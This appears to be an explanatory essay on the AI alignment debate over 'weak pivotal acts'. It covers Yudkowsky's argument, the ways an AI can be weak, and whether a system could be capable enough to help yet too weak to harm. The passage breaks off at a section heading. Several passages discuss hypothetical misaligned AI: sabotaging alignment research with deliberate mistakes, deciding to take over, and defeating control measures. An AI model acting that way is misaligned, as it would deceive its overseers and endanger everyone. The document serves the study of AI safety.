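# Which Kinds of AI Weakness Matter in the Debate over Weak Pivotal Acts

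## What is a weak pivotal act, and why would it need a weak AI?

A weak pivotal act is a hypothetical action that would stop anyone from building a world-destroying AI, using only an AI too weak to be dangerous itself. The idea comes from the literature on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued that no such act exists in point 7 of "AGI Ruin", his June 2022 list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI with at least the range of human abilities) will kill everyone. If he is wrong, developers may be able to avoid the hardest part of alignment by ending the danger with a system whose goals they never got right, but which is too weak to do much harm.

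### The acute risk period

MIRI (2017) described the strategic background in a fundraising appeal, reasoning backwards from a good long-run future. Nobody can yet say with much confidence what that future should look like, so humanity needs a stable period in which to find out. That requires first ending the acute risk period, the time in which some actor could build an AI that destroys the world and nothing reliably prevents it. MIRI's staff expected that ending it would take some new technology, which they thought was most likely to come from AGI systems working on a few concrete science and engineering tasks.

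Yudkowsky later put rough numbers on this in a dialogue with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, and much of the argument about weak AI goes back to that dialogue. They talked on 5 September 2021 over the chat service Discord, with Nate Soares of MIRI as moderator. The very lightly edited transcript appeared on the forum LessWrong on 15 November, according to *Pivotal Acts*, the site's index of posts on the subject. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and several others joined in later instalments. Yudkowsky asked readers to describe anything he said in it as a reply to Ngo, not as his main argument, because what he says in such conversations depends on what the other person is stuck on.

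Yudkowsky told Ngo that in the best case, with many social difficulties out of the way, only a few actors will have AGI for three months to two years, and during that window they can choose not to scale it up to the point where it destroys the world. After that, he said, too many people will have the code. In "AGI Ruin" he gives a similar figure, saying that two years after the leading actor can destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. He derives neither number, but his argument depends on the window closing, not on its exact length. He thinks restraint among the leading developers can only delay the closing, because chips keep spreading and researchers keep publishing better algorithms.

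### What counts as pivotal

Yudkowsky's definition of a pivotal act dates from 2015 and appears in *Pivotal act*, an entry on Arbital, an online reference work that covers alignment. Pivotal acts are "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". Until November 2021, the word "pivotal" also covered catastrophes. The entry warns against stretching the term, on the grounds that people who like a project will always find some roundabout way it might matter.

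The entry illustrates the threshold with a deck of cards dealt until an ace turns up. Each ace is a superintelligence, with red aces good and black aces fatal. Removing a low card or slowing the deal by one per cent leaves the game as it was. A joker that keeps every ace from appearing would change the game, and so would a card that turned the aces from one tenth red to nine tenths red. By this standard, curing cancer and proving the Riemann hypothesis are not pivotal. Scanning fifty human researchers into computers and running them at ten thousand times normal speed would be pivotal, because they could spend centuries of their own time on alignment while little time passed outside.

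How long the effect must last is less clear. When a LessWrong commenter suggested dropping a nuclear weapon on every semiconductor factory on Earth, Yudkowsky answered that this would be big but not pivotal, because a generation later people would have rebuilt the factories and everyone would be back in the same position. In *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* (2022), the LessWrong writer Raemon complained that people were using the term for anything that delays AGI by some years or decades. According to one reply, which seems right, a six-year delay is enough, but only if somebody has a second plan that needs six years to work. In the debate over weak acts, people mostly use the term in this practical way, to mean an action, done with the help of AI, that ends the acute risk period.

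Yudkowsky's stock example is to build self-replicating nanomachines that operate in the open air and have them melt every GPU (graphics processing unit), the type of chip on which developers train most large AI models. He told Ngo that this act is needlessly hard to align, because machines loose in the open world would have to get a great many details right, and that he has an easier one in mind. He declines to name it because he thinks every act strong enough lies outside the Overton window, the range of policies that people can respectably propose in public. The GPU example lets him discuss the power required while assuring anyone who is horrified that it isn't the plan. In "AGI Ruin" he calls the example a mild overestimate of the power required.

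The debate therefore has an upper mark for how strong the AI would have to be, but no lower one. That is awkward because the question is how weak an AI might suffice. Outsiders also can't check an act that its proponent keeps private.

The upper mark may also leave less margin than it appears to. Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory objected in *We should think about the pivotal act again* (2025) that people would make new GPUs unless something stopped them, indefinitely and against their will. Yudkowsky had already granted part of this, writing that the difficulty of a pivotal act includes whatever it takes to keep the situation stable afterwards. An AI that could only melt the chips once would therefore not be strong enough.

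### The argument that no weak act exists

Points 5, 6, 7 and 9 of "AGI Ruin" make up a single argument, which Yudkowsky does not lay out in steps. In steps it looks like this:

1. Several actors will be able to build an AI that destroys the world, and one of them will do it unless something stops them all. A developer who builds a harmless system and declares victory has not stopped anybody (point 5).
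2. While few actors have AGI, one of them must therefore use it for some single very large act that stops every rival project (point 6).
3. People cannot perform such an act today with the means they have. Their opponents are about as capable as they are and do not want the problem solved (point 7).
4. The AI must therefore be able to do things that people could not have worked out how to do themselves (point 7).
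5. Nothing that can do such things is safe merely because it is weak (point 7).
6. So there are no weak pivotal acts, and developers will have to run a system that could kill everyone, relying on its design to keep it from doing so (points 7 and 9).

Passive safety matters most here. A system is passively safe if it is harmless because it lacks the power to do great harm, even if its goals are bad. Yudkowsky's example is a sponge, and Arbital's are Google Maps and a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it. Nobody has to understand a sponge, or get anything right about it, to be safe from it. By contrast, Yudkowsky compares an AGI performing a pivotal act to the core of a nuclear reactor, which stays below the point of meltdown only as long as people actively maintain certain properties of its design.

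A weak AI is appealing for a pivotal act because engineers usually learn from failures, and they would survive the failures of a passively safe system. If a system can kill everyone, they have to get alignment right on what Yudkowsky calls the first critical try. A weak pivotal act would let them skip that try, or at least delay it until the world was stable and they had decades to prepare.

MIRI's 2017 strategy also recommends a kind of weakness, which is easy to confuse with this one. It calls for "minimal aligned AGI", a system with only the capabilities needed to end the acute risk period. Some readers took this as permission to cut corners on safety. Rob Bensinger of MIRI corrected them in *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"*, saying that developers should make alignment their top priority and also keep the system as limited as the task allows, because every further capability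 is one more thing to align. A good design should fail safely even if the system turns out much smarter than anyone intended. Bensinger's minimal AGI would still be dangerous if it weren't aligned, whereas the AI in a weak pivotal act has to be safe simply because it is weak.

Many newcomers resist the third premise, that people cannot end the acute risk period without AI. One LessWrong reader wondered why anybody would turn to nanomachines before trying hundreds of conversations with the heads of AI companies. Others answered that there are too many competitors in too many countries, that competitors would gain by cheating, and that verification is hard. Yudkowsky was more guarded about the premise in 2021, when he told Ngo that no such act "apparently exists so far as I can tell", than he was a year later. MIRI has since moved towards solutions that people could carry out themselves. *MIRI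 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* ranked policy and communications above research and named an international agreement among the institute's aims. An agreement that held would end the acute risk period without any AI, and so would refute the premise. It would not be a weak pivotal act, however, because no AI would have performed it.

A weak pivotal act must be something that people can't do without AI but that an AI too weak to be dangerous can do. Yudkowsky's fifth premise amounts to the claim that no such act exists, and "AGI Ruin" offers little support for it beyond the remark that people have looked and found none. One LessWrong reader argued that an AI weak enough to be safe without alignment could do hardly anything that a committed group of humans couldn't do without it. Another pointed out that an AI able to upset the plans of every rival laboratory could presumably upset the plans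 of its own. These are decent reasons to expect few such acts, but as a third reader said, it is hard to prove a negative. People have also kept suggesting candidates. In a September 2024 LessWrong post, for example, someone asked whether metal-eating bacteria would qualify.

The reasoning also has a gap. A system can do things no human can do without being dangerous, as a pocket calculator does. The argument therefore needs the further claim that the particular abilities that would stop every rival project are also the ones that make an AI dangerous. Yudkowsky supports this claim for melting GPUs by arguing that an AI that can design nanotechnology is working in a dangerous field at a dangerous level. He says that any realistic way of stopping the other projects would also involve such work, but he shows this only for the GPU example, which by his own account is not the easiest act to align.

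Andrew Critch, in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), quotes the core of point 7 with approval and concludes that no single institution should attempt a pivotal act, because the intention alone would frighten its rivals into racing. He would prefer a "pivotal process", in which many states and companies each carry out part of the change.

### What "weak" refers to

The phrase "weak pivotal act" causes some of the confusion, because "weak" describes the act although it is the AI that has to be weak. A reader who had often seen the slogan "there are no weak pivotal acts" but could not find an explanation asked in a LessWrong question thread why a swarm of nanobots that eat only evil AGIs would not count as weak. The reader had assumed that "weak" meant something like politically inoffensive, and guessed that the plan might not qualify because hunting down AGIs is too active or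 because it is illegal. Somebody replied that a weak act is one that is safe because of its weakness, so any plan that ends in catastrophe if the AI turns out to be misaligned is not weak.

The mistake is understandable given Yudkowsky's own wording. In the same paragraph that denies the existence of weak pivotal acts, he mocks "weaksauce Overton-abiding stuff", such as using GPT-4 on Twitter to improve public debate with scientifically literate arguments. That proposal is politically mild and also uses a weak AI, so it doesn't help readers distinguish the two.

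Yudkowsky thinks an inoffensive pivotal act can require a very strong AI. In the 2021 dialogue, Ngo suggested using AI to make progress on alignment faster than humans can. This sounds like the mildest pivotal act of all, since it wouldn't involve breaking laws or melting chips. Yudkowsky replied that it would take a more dangerous AI than nanotechnology would, because the system would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail.

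The thread's answer is that the AI has to be weak in order to be safe, but it doesn't specify what the AI has to be weak at. Ngo raised this problem in the dialogue by asking whether developers might build AIs that understand the world much better than humans do but are much less "agentic", meaning less equipped to pursue goals of their own. Such a system would be strong by one measure and weak by another, and the word "weak" in point 7 doesn't distinguish between them. An AI might also be weak in how far ahead it plans, how hard it searches, how much it does without a human's approval, or how many subjects it has mastered. In which of these respects does it have to be weak to be passively safe, and can it be strong enough in the others to end the acute risk period?

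## In what ways can an AI be weak, and how is each measured?

An AI system can be weak in one sense and strong in another, so comparing systems by weakness requires specifying the sense. A thermostat can run the heating for years without anyone's approval, but it can do nothing else. A chess engine beats every human player and can only play chess. A chatbot can discuss law, cookery and chemistry, but it does nothing until somebody writes to it. A coding agent, which is a language model connected to tools for editing files and running programs, can build a piece of software from a one-line request, though many users make it ask before running each command.

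### Raw capability

Raw capability is how well a system performs on hard cognitive tasks, regardless of what causes it to attempt them. A thermostat has almost none, although it has more autonomy than most software. Researchers usually measure capability with benchmarks, each a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A high score is informative only if the benchmark has construct validity, meaning that it measures the ability its makers meant it to measure. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (*Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, 2026) searched 1,304 papers for a benchmark good enough to guide the use of AI agents in government, and found none that met all their criteria. They also cite earlier surveys in which over 80 per cent of benchmarks reported only the share of exactly correct answers, and fewer than a fifth of studies checked whether a difference between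 two systems could be due to chance.

A score on its own is also hard to interpret, so in 2023 Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a scale that compares AI systems with people. An "emerging" system does at least as well as an unskilled human. A "competent" system matches the median skilled adult, an "expert" system matches the 90th percentile of skilled adults, and an "exceptional" system matches the 99th. A "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) reproduces the scale in a survey of ways to measure agents.

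The debate over pivotal acts is about how far above the best human an AI would have to be, and this scale doesn't distinguish between AIs above that point. The AI in a weak pivotal act has to outdo people at something, so it belongs in the top level for that task, just as a chess engine does for chess.

### Domain breadth

Domain breadth is the range of subjects and kinds of task in which a system is competent. Morris and colleagues distinguish only between narrow and general systems. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) object that breadth comes in degrees and propose a scale from G.0, a system that can do nothing in any domain, to G.5, a system that can do every human cognitive task. A G.1 system has mastered a single task, such as one game, and can't transfer the skill even to a closely related task. A G.2 system can do a family of related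 tasks, such as board games in general. A G.3 system works across domains that require different abilities, such as linguistic, logical and creative ones, and a G.4 system works across most domains of human thought.

A chess engine has superhuman capability but is only at G.1, while an early chatbot could attempt nearly any task but was mediocre at nearly all of them. One weakness of the scale is that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't specify how good a system must be to count as having "mastered" a domain. A chatbot is very broad if the bar is an unskilled human, but much narrower if the bar is a professional. A breadth rating therefore means little without a capability rating.

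### Agency

Agency is the degree to which a system has its own goals about the world and selects its outputs to achieve them. Ngo gave a detailed account of agency in "AGI safety from first principles" (2020), the year before his dialogue with Yudkowsky. He distinguishes the goals that designers or evolution selected a system to serve from the goals the system itself has. Insects, for example, build complicated societies without understanding what the societies are for. He suggests that for a system to have its own goals, it needs six traits, and it can have more or less of each.

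| Trait | What it involves | A system that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | Understanding that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world | A physics model with a rich picture of the world that does not include itself |
| Planning | Considering a wide range of possible sequences of actions, including long ones | A question-answerer that only ever considers which subproblem to solve next |
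| Consequentialism | Choosing among plans by the value of their outcomes | A system that follows rules about which actions are acceptable |
| Scale | Taking account of effects far away and far in the future | A system that cares only about small, local events |
| Coherence | Working as a unit towards the plan it judges best | A person whose impulses defeat their considered aims |
| Flexibility | Changing the plan when circumstances change | An insect that repeats a routine after it has stopped being useful |

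Planning and consequentialism together amount to consequentialist planning, which means searching over possible actions for those predicted to bring about a chosen outcome. A chess engine does this very well and responds flexibly to its opponent's moves. But it has no model of itself as part of the world, and its goals don't extend beyond the board, so it combines great capability with very little agency as Ngo understands it. He credits a GPS navigator with some consequentialism because it reroutes drivers around traffic, and a calculator with probably none of the traits that make up agency.

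Ngo offers the list as a starting point and attaches no numbers to it. The closest thing to a score is the Functional Intentionality Test, published by Chiappetta and Mahari in 2026 and described by Lassiter and Bent. It rates a system from 0 to 4 on each of five traits: purpose, foresight, volition, commitment over time, and coherence. A system that scores 0 for purpose only reacts, while one that scores 4 keeps to its goals across different contexts. To score 4 for foresight, a system must reliably forecast the results of several alternative courses of action.

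The test has no separate score for self-awareness or for the scale of a system's goals. It also rates behaviour, so an assistant that tenaciously pursues its user's goal could score the same for purpose and commitment as one pursuing a goal of its own. This is a serious gap in assessing passive safety, which concerns what happens if the system's own goals are bad.

Writers on AI governance often use the word "agency" for something else. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define it as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, and in practice they tie it to the tools a system can use. A program that can call a calculator but can't browse the web has low agency in their sense, even if it does calculations all day without supervision. Agency in this sense describes the actions an operator permits, which can be few or many whether the system has strong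 goals or none.

### Planning horizon

A system's planning horizon is how far ahead, or over how long a task, it can plan and act coherently. This is different from how long it can keep running, since a thermostat may run for twenty years without planning ahead. A chatbot that answers a hard chemistry question in a single reply may have expert capability, but its horizon is short if it stops acting coherently after a few more steps.

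The definition covers both planning ahead and persisting at a task, and an AI can do one without the other. A chess engine looks many moves ahead but starts a new search at each turn, so it never has to remember its earlier plans. A coding agent may work on one job for an hour while planning only the next few edits.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest counting the steps in the plans a system can reliably carry out and comparing that number with the steps people need for similar tasks. The research organisation METR, for example, rates AI systems by how long their tasks would take a human. Cruder tests measure persistence. On the commitment part of the Functional Intentionality Test, a system scores 0 if it abandons tasks at once, 1 if it persists for two or three steps, and the top score only if it continues despite deliberate attempts to divert it. Lassiter and Bent also report tests by Meshkov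 (2026) that measure whether an agent still uses earlier information correctly as a task goes on. Meshkov sets the threshold at 95 per cent correct use over two or three steps and 70 per cent over eight or more, though eight steps is a very short horizon for an agent that can work for most of an hour.

### Optimization power

Optimization power is how small a target a system can hit among the possible outcomes. Yudkowsky proposed a way to put a number on it in *Measuring Optimization Power*, an essay of October 2008. The calculation needs a ranking of the possible outcomes from best to worst, and a measure of how likely each would be if nothing were steering. Take the outcome that the system reached, and add up the probability of every outcome at least as good. If the total is *p*, then

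optimization power in bits = −log₂ *p*

Suppose a system reaches the fourth best of 1,024 equally likely outcomes. Four outcomes are at least as good as that one, so *p* is 4/1,024, or 1/256. Since 256 is 2 to the eighth power, the system has exerted 8 bits. Each additional bit halves *p*. Reaching the best outcome would score 10 bits, the maximum for 1,024 outcomes.

The score depends heavily on both the baseline probabilities and the ranking of outcomes. If the four best outcomes had a combined probability of one quarter, the same result would score only 2 bits. With the original probabilities, reversing the ranking would make 1,021 outcomes at least as good as the one reached, and the score would fall to about 0.004 bits. The baseline matters as much for real systems. A sensible sentence from a chatbot is extremely improbable among random strings of letters, so it scores a great many bits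 against that baseline, but it may score hardly any against the sentences people ordinarily write. The same chatbot can therefore be classed as a strong or a weak optimizer, depending on which baseline someone chooses.

A thermostat's optimization power is easier to measure. If a room would otherwise be equally likely to have any temperature in a 32-degree range, a thermostat that keeps it within the single preferred degree exerts 5 bits of optimization power. This is very little, although the thermostat has nearly complete autonomy.

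Readers of the essay complained, with some justification, that the formula ignores how many attempts a system makes. A program that picks blindly from the 1,024 outcomes and keeps the best of 256 picks will land in the top four about 63 per cent of the time. When it does, it has exerted at least 8 bits without understanding anything. Another commenter observed that wealth and power also let people reach outcomes that would otherwise be unlikely. Yudkowsky's broader definition of intelligence, "efficient cross-domain optimization", partly meets both points, since it also requires economy of effort and success in many domains. But the formula includes neither, and he concedes that nobody can calculate the exact figure for most real problems. People in the debate who call an AI a powerful or weak optimizer almost never have a number in mind.

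### Autonomy

Autonomy is how much a system does without a human directing or approving each step. A chatbot that waits for the user after every reply has little of it, however capable it is. Scales of autonomy go back to a ten-level one that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote-controlled work under the sea, according to *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026). Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted theirs from the levels that the Society of Automotive Engineers uses for self-driving cars:

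- A.0, none: the system can act only as the person in charge dictates.
- A.1, restricted: it can carry out one automated task, and the person directly oversees the rest.
- A.2, partial: it can carry out a range of tasks, but the person must stay engaged and be ready to take over.
- A.3, intermediate: it does most tasks alone and relies on the person for critical decisions.
- A.4, high: it does everything alone in certain circumstances, with oversight outside them.
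- A.5, full: it does everything without oversight or control.

They argue that full autonomy is undesirable unless the system's effects are contained, its aims are robustly aligned and its capabilities are significantly limited.

Feng and colleagues instead describe an agent's autonomy by the role it leaves to the user. They illustrate five levels with the same agent, tools and request, which is for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. At L1, the user is an operator, who plans the research while the agent suggests search terms and summarises reports. At L2, the user is a collaborator, who edits the agent's plan, divides up the work and can take over any part of it. At L3, the user is a consultant, and the agent leads but asks for preferences, such as which literature to explore further. At L4, the user is an approver, whom the agent contacts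 only when it meets an obstacle like a login screen or needs a signature for something consequential. At L5, the user is an observer, who can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

The levels on the two scales do not correspond number for number. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 agents in public use, treats Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's A.3 as equivalent to L2.

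Feng and colleagues propose measuring autonomy with an "assisted evaluation." Testers first run the agent on a set of tasks with no human help. If it reaches a chosen standard, it counts as L5. Otherwise a person joins in, at first only to approve or reject actions and then more actively with each round, until the agent reaches the standard. Its level depends on how much help it needed. This seems to conflict with their own view that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability. An agent whose developers told it to stop and ask could receive the same low level as an agent that fails when left alone, even though only the first would become more autonomous if its instructions were changed.

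### Profiles of real systems

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate four systems on autonomy, breadth, efficacy and goal complexity. Efficacy combines how much an agent can change its surroundings with how consequential those surroundings are, so an agent with complete control of a simulation gets the same rating, E.3, as one with slight control over physical objects. Goal complexity, the dimension closest to planning horizon, runs from GC.0 (no goal) through GC.2 (a single goal that takes a complicated sequence of actions) to GC.5 (the system can generate its own goals without limit).

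| System, narrowest first | Breadth | Autonomy | Goal complexity | Efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | G.1 | A.3 | GC.2 | E.1 |
| Waymo self-driving car | G.2 | A.4 | GC.4 | E.4 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | G.3 | A.2 | GC.3 | E.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | G.3 | A.3 | GC.4 | E.3 |

AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's leading Go players, has the lowest rating for efficacy, goal complexity and breadth. It can look like the weakest system in the table because Kasirzadeh and Gabriel have no scale for raw capability or optimization power. A person choosing a weak AI from these profiles might therefore pick AlphaGo, which may be perfectly safe but is weak only in some of the senses at issue. The Waymo car is much broader than AlphaGo and much narrower than either language model, but it has the highest autonomy of the four because it drives passengers through real traffic.

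The language models in the table are also several generations old. A more current example is Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, running on one of the company's 2026 models. On the same scales, a reasonable rating for its goal complexity is GC.4, since it breaks a large job into many subgoals and balances them. Its breadth is at least G.3 and arguably G.4. Staufer and colleagues exclude agents that can only write code from their index, but they include Claude Code because it can do general work by writing and running programs. Its efficacy is E.3 or E.4. The rating is uncertain because the scale has levels for agents that act in simulations, through people or on physical objects, but no clear level for an agent that runs commands on a live computer.

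The system's autonomy rating depends on the user's settings. By default, the user must approve each action, which suggests a rating of A.2. Switching on automatic approval brings the rating closer to A.4, even though the model is the same.

### The model and its deployment

The Claude Code example shows that a weakness in a model's deployment, meaning the product and settings through which people use it, can be removed much faster than a weakness in the trained model itself. Raw capability, breadth and agency come mainly from training, so a developer usually has to train the model further to change them substantially. Autonomy and permitted actions depend on how the system is set up, and an operator can change them in a minute by approving all future commands or connecting the model to a bank account.

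Users change how much autonomy they give an agent as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions. In Claude Code, it found that people with fewer than 50 sessions approve everything automatically about 20 per cent of the time, and that by 750 sessions the share is above 40 per cent. Stretches of uninterrupted work at the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. This growth didn't jump when new models came out, which suggests that better models were only part of the cause. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Automatic approval therefore doesn't always mean that nobody is watching, and a measure that counts only approvals will overstate how autonomous these agents are.

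A single product can cover most of the scale. Staufer and colleagues place OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent anywhere from L2 to L4, and note that users can also ask plain questions in the same chat window, at L1, so they may not realise when a request will trigger actions on the web. They rate the browser agent Perplexity Comet at L4 to L5. Companies that build agents on HubSpot's platform must by default approve the agents' actions, but they can let the agents run in the background without approval.

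Planning horizon and optimization power depend on both the model and its deployment. Training limits how long a model can stay coherent and how good a solution it can find. An operator can set a lower limit by restricting the number of steps or attempts. The blind program in the earlier example loses between three and four bits of optimization power on average if its owner lets it make 16 picks instead of 256. The owner can restore the other 240 picks at any time.

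Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that even a model's own properties can change greatly when developers add memory, tools or a procedure for reasoning step by step. For example, a calculator lets a model multiply large numbers that it couldn't multiply alone. Anyone who claims that a model is too weak to do something therefore has to say which of these additions it had when it was tested.

### Where the definitions overlap

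Some of the six senses overlap by definition. Ngo's agency includes planning over long sequences and attention to distant effects, so a system with a very short planning horizon can't be highly agentic in his sense. Morris and colleagues call a general system "expert" only if it reaches the 90th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, so their rating combines capability with breadth. Yudkowsky's definition of intelligence combines breadth with optimization power.

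Feng's levels of autonomy also depend on planning horizon, because from L3 upwards the agent plans and acts over extended periods. A simpler OECD scale, which Lassiter and Bent also reproduce, has four levels that depend only on whether a system recommends actions, waits for approval, acts unless someone stops it, or acts with no human involved. A thermostat is at the top of that scale, which seems right for a measure of autonomy alone.

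Optimization power overlaps with agency in a less obvious way. The bits formula requires a ranking of outcomes, which doesn't have to be the system's own, though it is easy to assume that it is. An engineer can score a chess engine by how much they themselves prefer each result, whether or not the engine wants anything. A system with no agency can therefore score high, and anyone who takes a high score as evidence that the engine wants to win has already assumed that it has agency.

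These overlaps can make AI abilities look more closely related than they are. If researchers find that agency and planning horizon rise together, for example, part of the correlation may arise because both measures count long plans.

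## Could an AI be capable enough to help and still too weak to harm?

The plainest way for an AI to be weak is to have low raw capability. Suppose for the moment that raw capability is a single dial and that every AI has a setting on it. Two settings then matter:

- *S*, the safe ceiling, is the highest capability at which a system is still passively safe.
- *P*, the pivotal floor, is the lowest capability with which a system could perform a pivotal act.

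A weak pivotal act is possible only if *P* is no higher than *S*. Yudkowsky's claim that there are no weak pivotal acts means that *P* is higher. Suppose, for illustration, that a very able human is at 100. If *S* is 130 and *P* is 120, developers can build a system at 125 and use it to end the acute risk period without depending on its goals being good. If *S* is 90 and *P* is 150, a developer who stops at 90 has a harmless system that is too weak to end that period, and every system between 90 and 150 is dangerous but still too weak to help.

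Yudkowsky's claim concerns only the order of the two thresholds. Someone can think that a moderately superhuman AI would be harmless and still agree with him, as long as they think a pivotal act would require a more capable one.

The thresholds also rest on different assumptions about the AI's goals. *S* has to hold even for a system with bad goals. But such a system may not try to help, so knowing *P* is useful only if people can get honest work out of it or catch dishonest work. An AI too weak to attack anyone could still hand over alignment research with a deliberate mistake in it. If developers then built a much stronger system on that research, the weak AI would have done great harm.

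### Where Yudkowsky puts the thresholds

In the 2021 dialogue between Ngo and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky argued for a high *P* in half a sentence, saying of the pivotal act that "if it didn't require superintelligence, we could go do that thing right now". He knew of no pivotal act that people could do now, so he concluded that one requires superintelligence. By this reasoning, a mind barely above human level would not be enough, because people could already do more or less whatever it could do.

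Ngo then asked, in effect, where *S* is. He wanted to know how far above human level a system trained only to answer questions and understand the world could get before it decided to take over. Yudkowsky usually regards the difference in intelligence between a village idiot and Einstein as very narrow, but he said this was one of the rare cases where it matters. He thought people could probably get some outputs from an AGI at the village idiot's level without destroying the world, if it had trained only on subjects like mathematics and its developers were right about what was going on inside it. He had "more concern about the Einstein level".

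Together these remarks put *S* below *P*, as Yudkowsky's argument requires. *S* is somewhere around or below Einstein's level, and *P* is above anything people can do, Einstein included. Neither remark is enough by itself. If people can't perform a pivotal act today, *P* is above present human ability, but that doesn't show how dangerous an AI at that level would be. The placement of *S* is also very tentative. "More concern" is much weaker than a claim that an Einstein-level AI would kill everyone, and Yudkowsky offered no calculation or experiment to locate the danger.

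He had a further reason for pessimism that would apply even if *S* were higher than *P*. He expected less than five years to pass between AGI of roughly human level and AGI that destroys the world if someone runs it through more rounds of computation on more GPUs, though he allowed that reality might surprise him. So the owner of a safe system between *P* and *S* might be able to push it past *S* just by buying hardware, and so might anyone who stole a copy.

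### Why not do it now?

The weakest step in the argument is the one from "people can't do it" to "it takes a superintelligence". If people cannot perform a pivotal act today, the reason could be that they lack the necessary speed, numbers or patience, and not, as Yudkowsky thinks, that the act requires intelligence beyond the human range.

Arbital's fifty scanned researchers are an example. None is smarter than a human, but at ten thousand times normal speed they would do 500,000 researcher-years of work in one calendar year. Even in three months, the shortest window Yudkowsky allows, each would have 2,500 years to think. The only obstacle to assembling such a team now is that nobody can scan a brain, and an AI developer with a human-level system and a lot of chips would not need to.

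One could reply that fifty people at that speed count as a superintelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the word this way in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he distinguishes three kinds. Speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do but much faster, collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds working together, and quality superintelligence is as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. If Yudkowsky's "superintelligence" covers all three, his sentence may well be true, but it doesn't follow that any single mind in the system has to think thoughts that people can't.

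Quantity can replace quality only so far, partly because thinking isn't the only thing that takes time. A project might take people twenty years, with fifteen spent thinking and five spent waiting for experiments, factories and other people's decisions. At ten thousand times human speed, the thinking would take about thirteen hours, but the five years of waiting would remain, and that is longer than Yudkowsky's whole window. Fast copies would therefore speed up a pivotal act made almost entirely of thought far more than one that involves building things in the world, unless the copies found a quicker way to build them.

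Some problems may also need an idea that no number of ordinary thinkers would reach in the time available. Yudkowsky made a similar point to Ngo when they discussed how much an AI scientist would need to act on the world. He said that asking people in the sixteenth century for a single mRNA vaccine is not much different from asking them for a vast number. The underlying abilities matter more than the amount produced. That seems right about the sixteenth century, but later generations who were no cleverer did develop mRNA vaccines after four hundred years of accumulated work.

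Copies of one model also share its blind spots. When METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 before release, the model solved some software tasks that no public model METR had tried before could solve. On a more open-ended research task, however, it chose poorly which measures of success to focus on and which information to put first. A thousand copies with that weakness would probably do a lot of excellent work on the wrong question. This is a limit of one model in June 2026, and better training may remove it, but until then extra copies add less than you would expect from their number.

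Copying also lowers the safe ceiling, which is the bigger problem for a *weak* pivotal act. A single human-level AI with bad goals is perhaps as dangerous as one clever criminal, but a hundred thousand fast copies with the same goals would be closer to a hostile country. Arbital's fifty researchers avoid this problem only because they are humans, presumably assumed to want a good outcome, and not because they are weak. With copies of an AI, developers have to consider whether the whole group is below *S*, and a group that can outdo every human institution at alignment research may well not be.

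People can check the work of many human-level AIs more easily than the work of a single mind far above Einstein. If each copy reasons at about a human level, a human expert can follow any one step and see whether it makes sense, even if nobody could read all the steps, whereas the single mind may take no step that anyone can follow. "We could do it now" is a poor test of how intelligent each AI would have to be, but using many human-level AIs instead of one far smarter mind means relying on checks as well as on weakness.

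### Arguments that a usable gap exists

A LessWrong reader who commented under the dialogue argued that some room must exist below *P*. The reader was defending bootstrapping, the alignment strategy of building a relatively weak aligned AI and having it make superhumanly fast progress on alignment. The reader and Yudkowsky both think that alignment research is productive and that it is unproductive for people to attempt a pivotal act directly today. The reader inferred that some range of AI capability should be enough for superhuman alignment research but not for a pivotal act, though they conceded that AI might cross this range very quickly.

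The argument shows only that an AI somewhat better than people could contribute to alignment research, since people have made progress on plenty of problems that they never solved. It doesn't show that such an AI could finish the job, and Yudkowsky thinks that finishing it would require a more dangerous AI than nanotechnology would. The strategy also calls for a weak AI that is already aligned. Aligning a weak system is presumably easier than aligning a strong one, but relying on alignment isn't passive safety.

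Ngo argued that even if sufficiently intelligent systems do end up pursuing goals in the world, there is probably a lot of space between human intelligence and the level at which that happens. He reasoned that evolution optimised human brains very little for science and a great deal for getting food, allies and status, so an AI as good at science as Einstein should be much easier to build than one that is as good at taking over the world. Yudkowsky accepted that this was literally true, but replied that people who don't know what the two skills have in common will overestimate how far they can push an AI's scientific ability before it also becomes able to take over. Ngo was no longer measuring capability on a single scale, since his AI would be strong at one thing and weak at another. Whether that can work, through narrow expertise or through planning without goals, is a separate dispute.

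Another way to keep a useful AI too weak to do harm is to confine it. Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research set out a version of this in "The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled" (2024). They want AI companies to adopt safety measures that would prevent a catastrophe even if the AI were misaligned and deliberately trying to defeat the measures. They think companies could do this without any fundamental research breakthrough for the first AIs useful enough to transform research, but they don't expect it to keep working for AIs vastly smarter than people.

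Confinement raises *S*. A slightly superhuman model that could do serious damage with an open internet connection may be able to do little from inside a sealed computer where other programs and people inspect everything it writes. The safe ceiling therefore depends partly on the model's surroundings. But confinement tends to raise *P* as well, because a confined system can't melt GPUs itself and has to work through the people who read its output. This kind of safety also lapses if somebody misconfigures the container, which makes it more like Yudkowsky's reactor core than his sponge.

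### Christiano's reply

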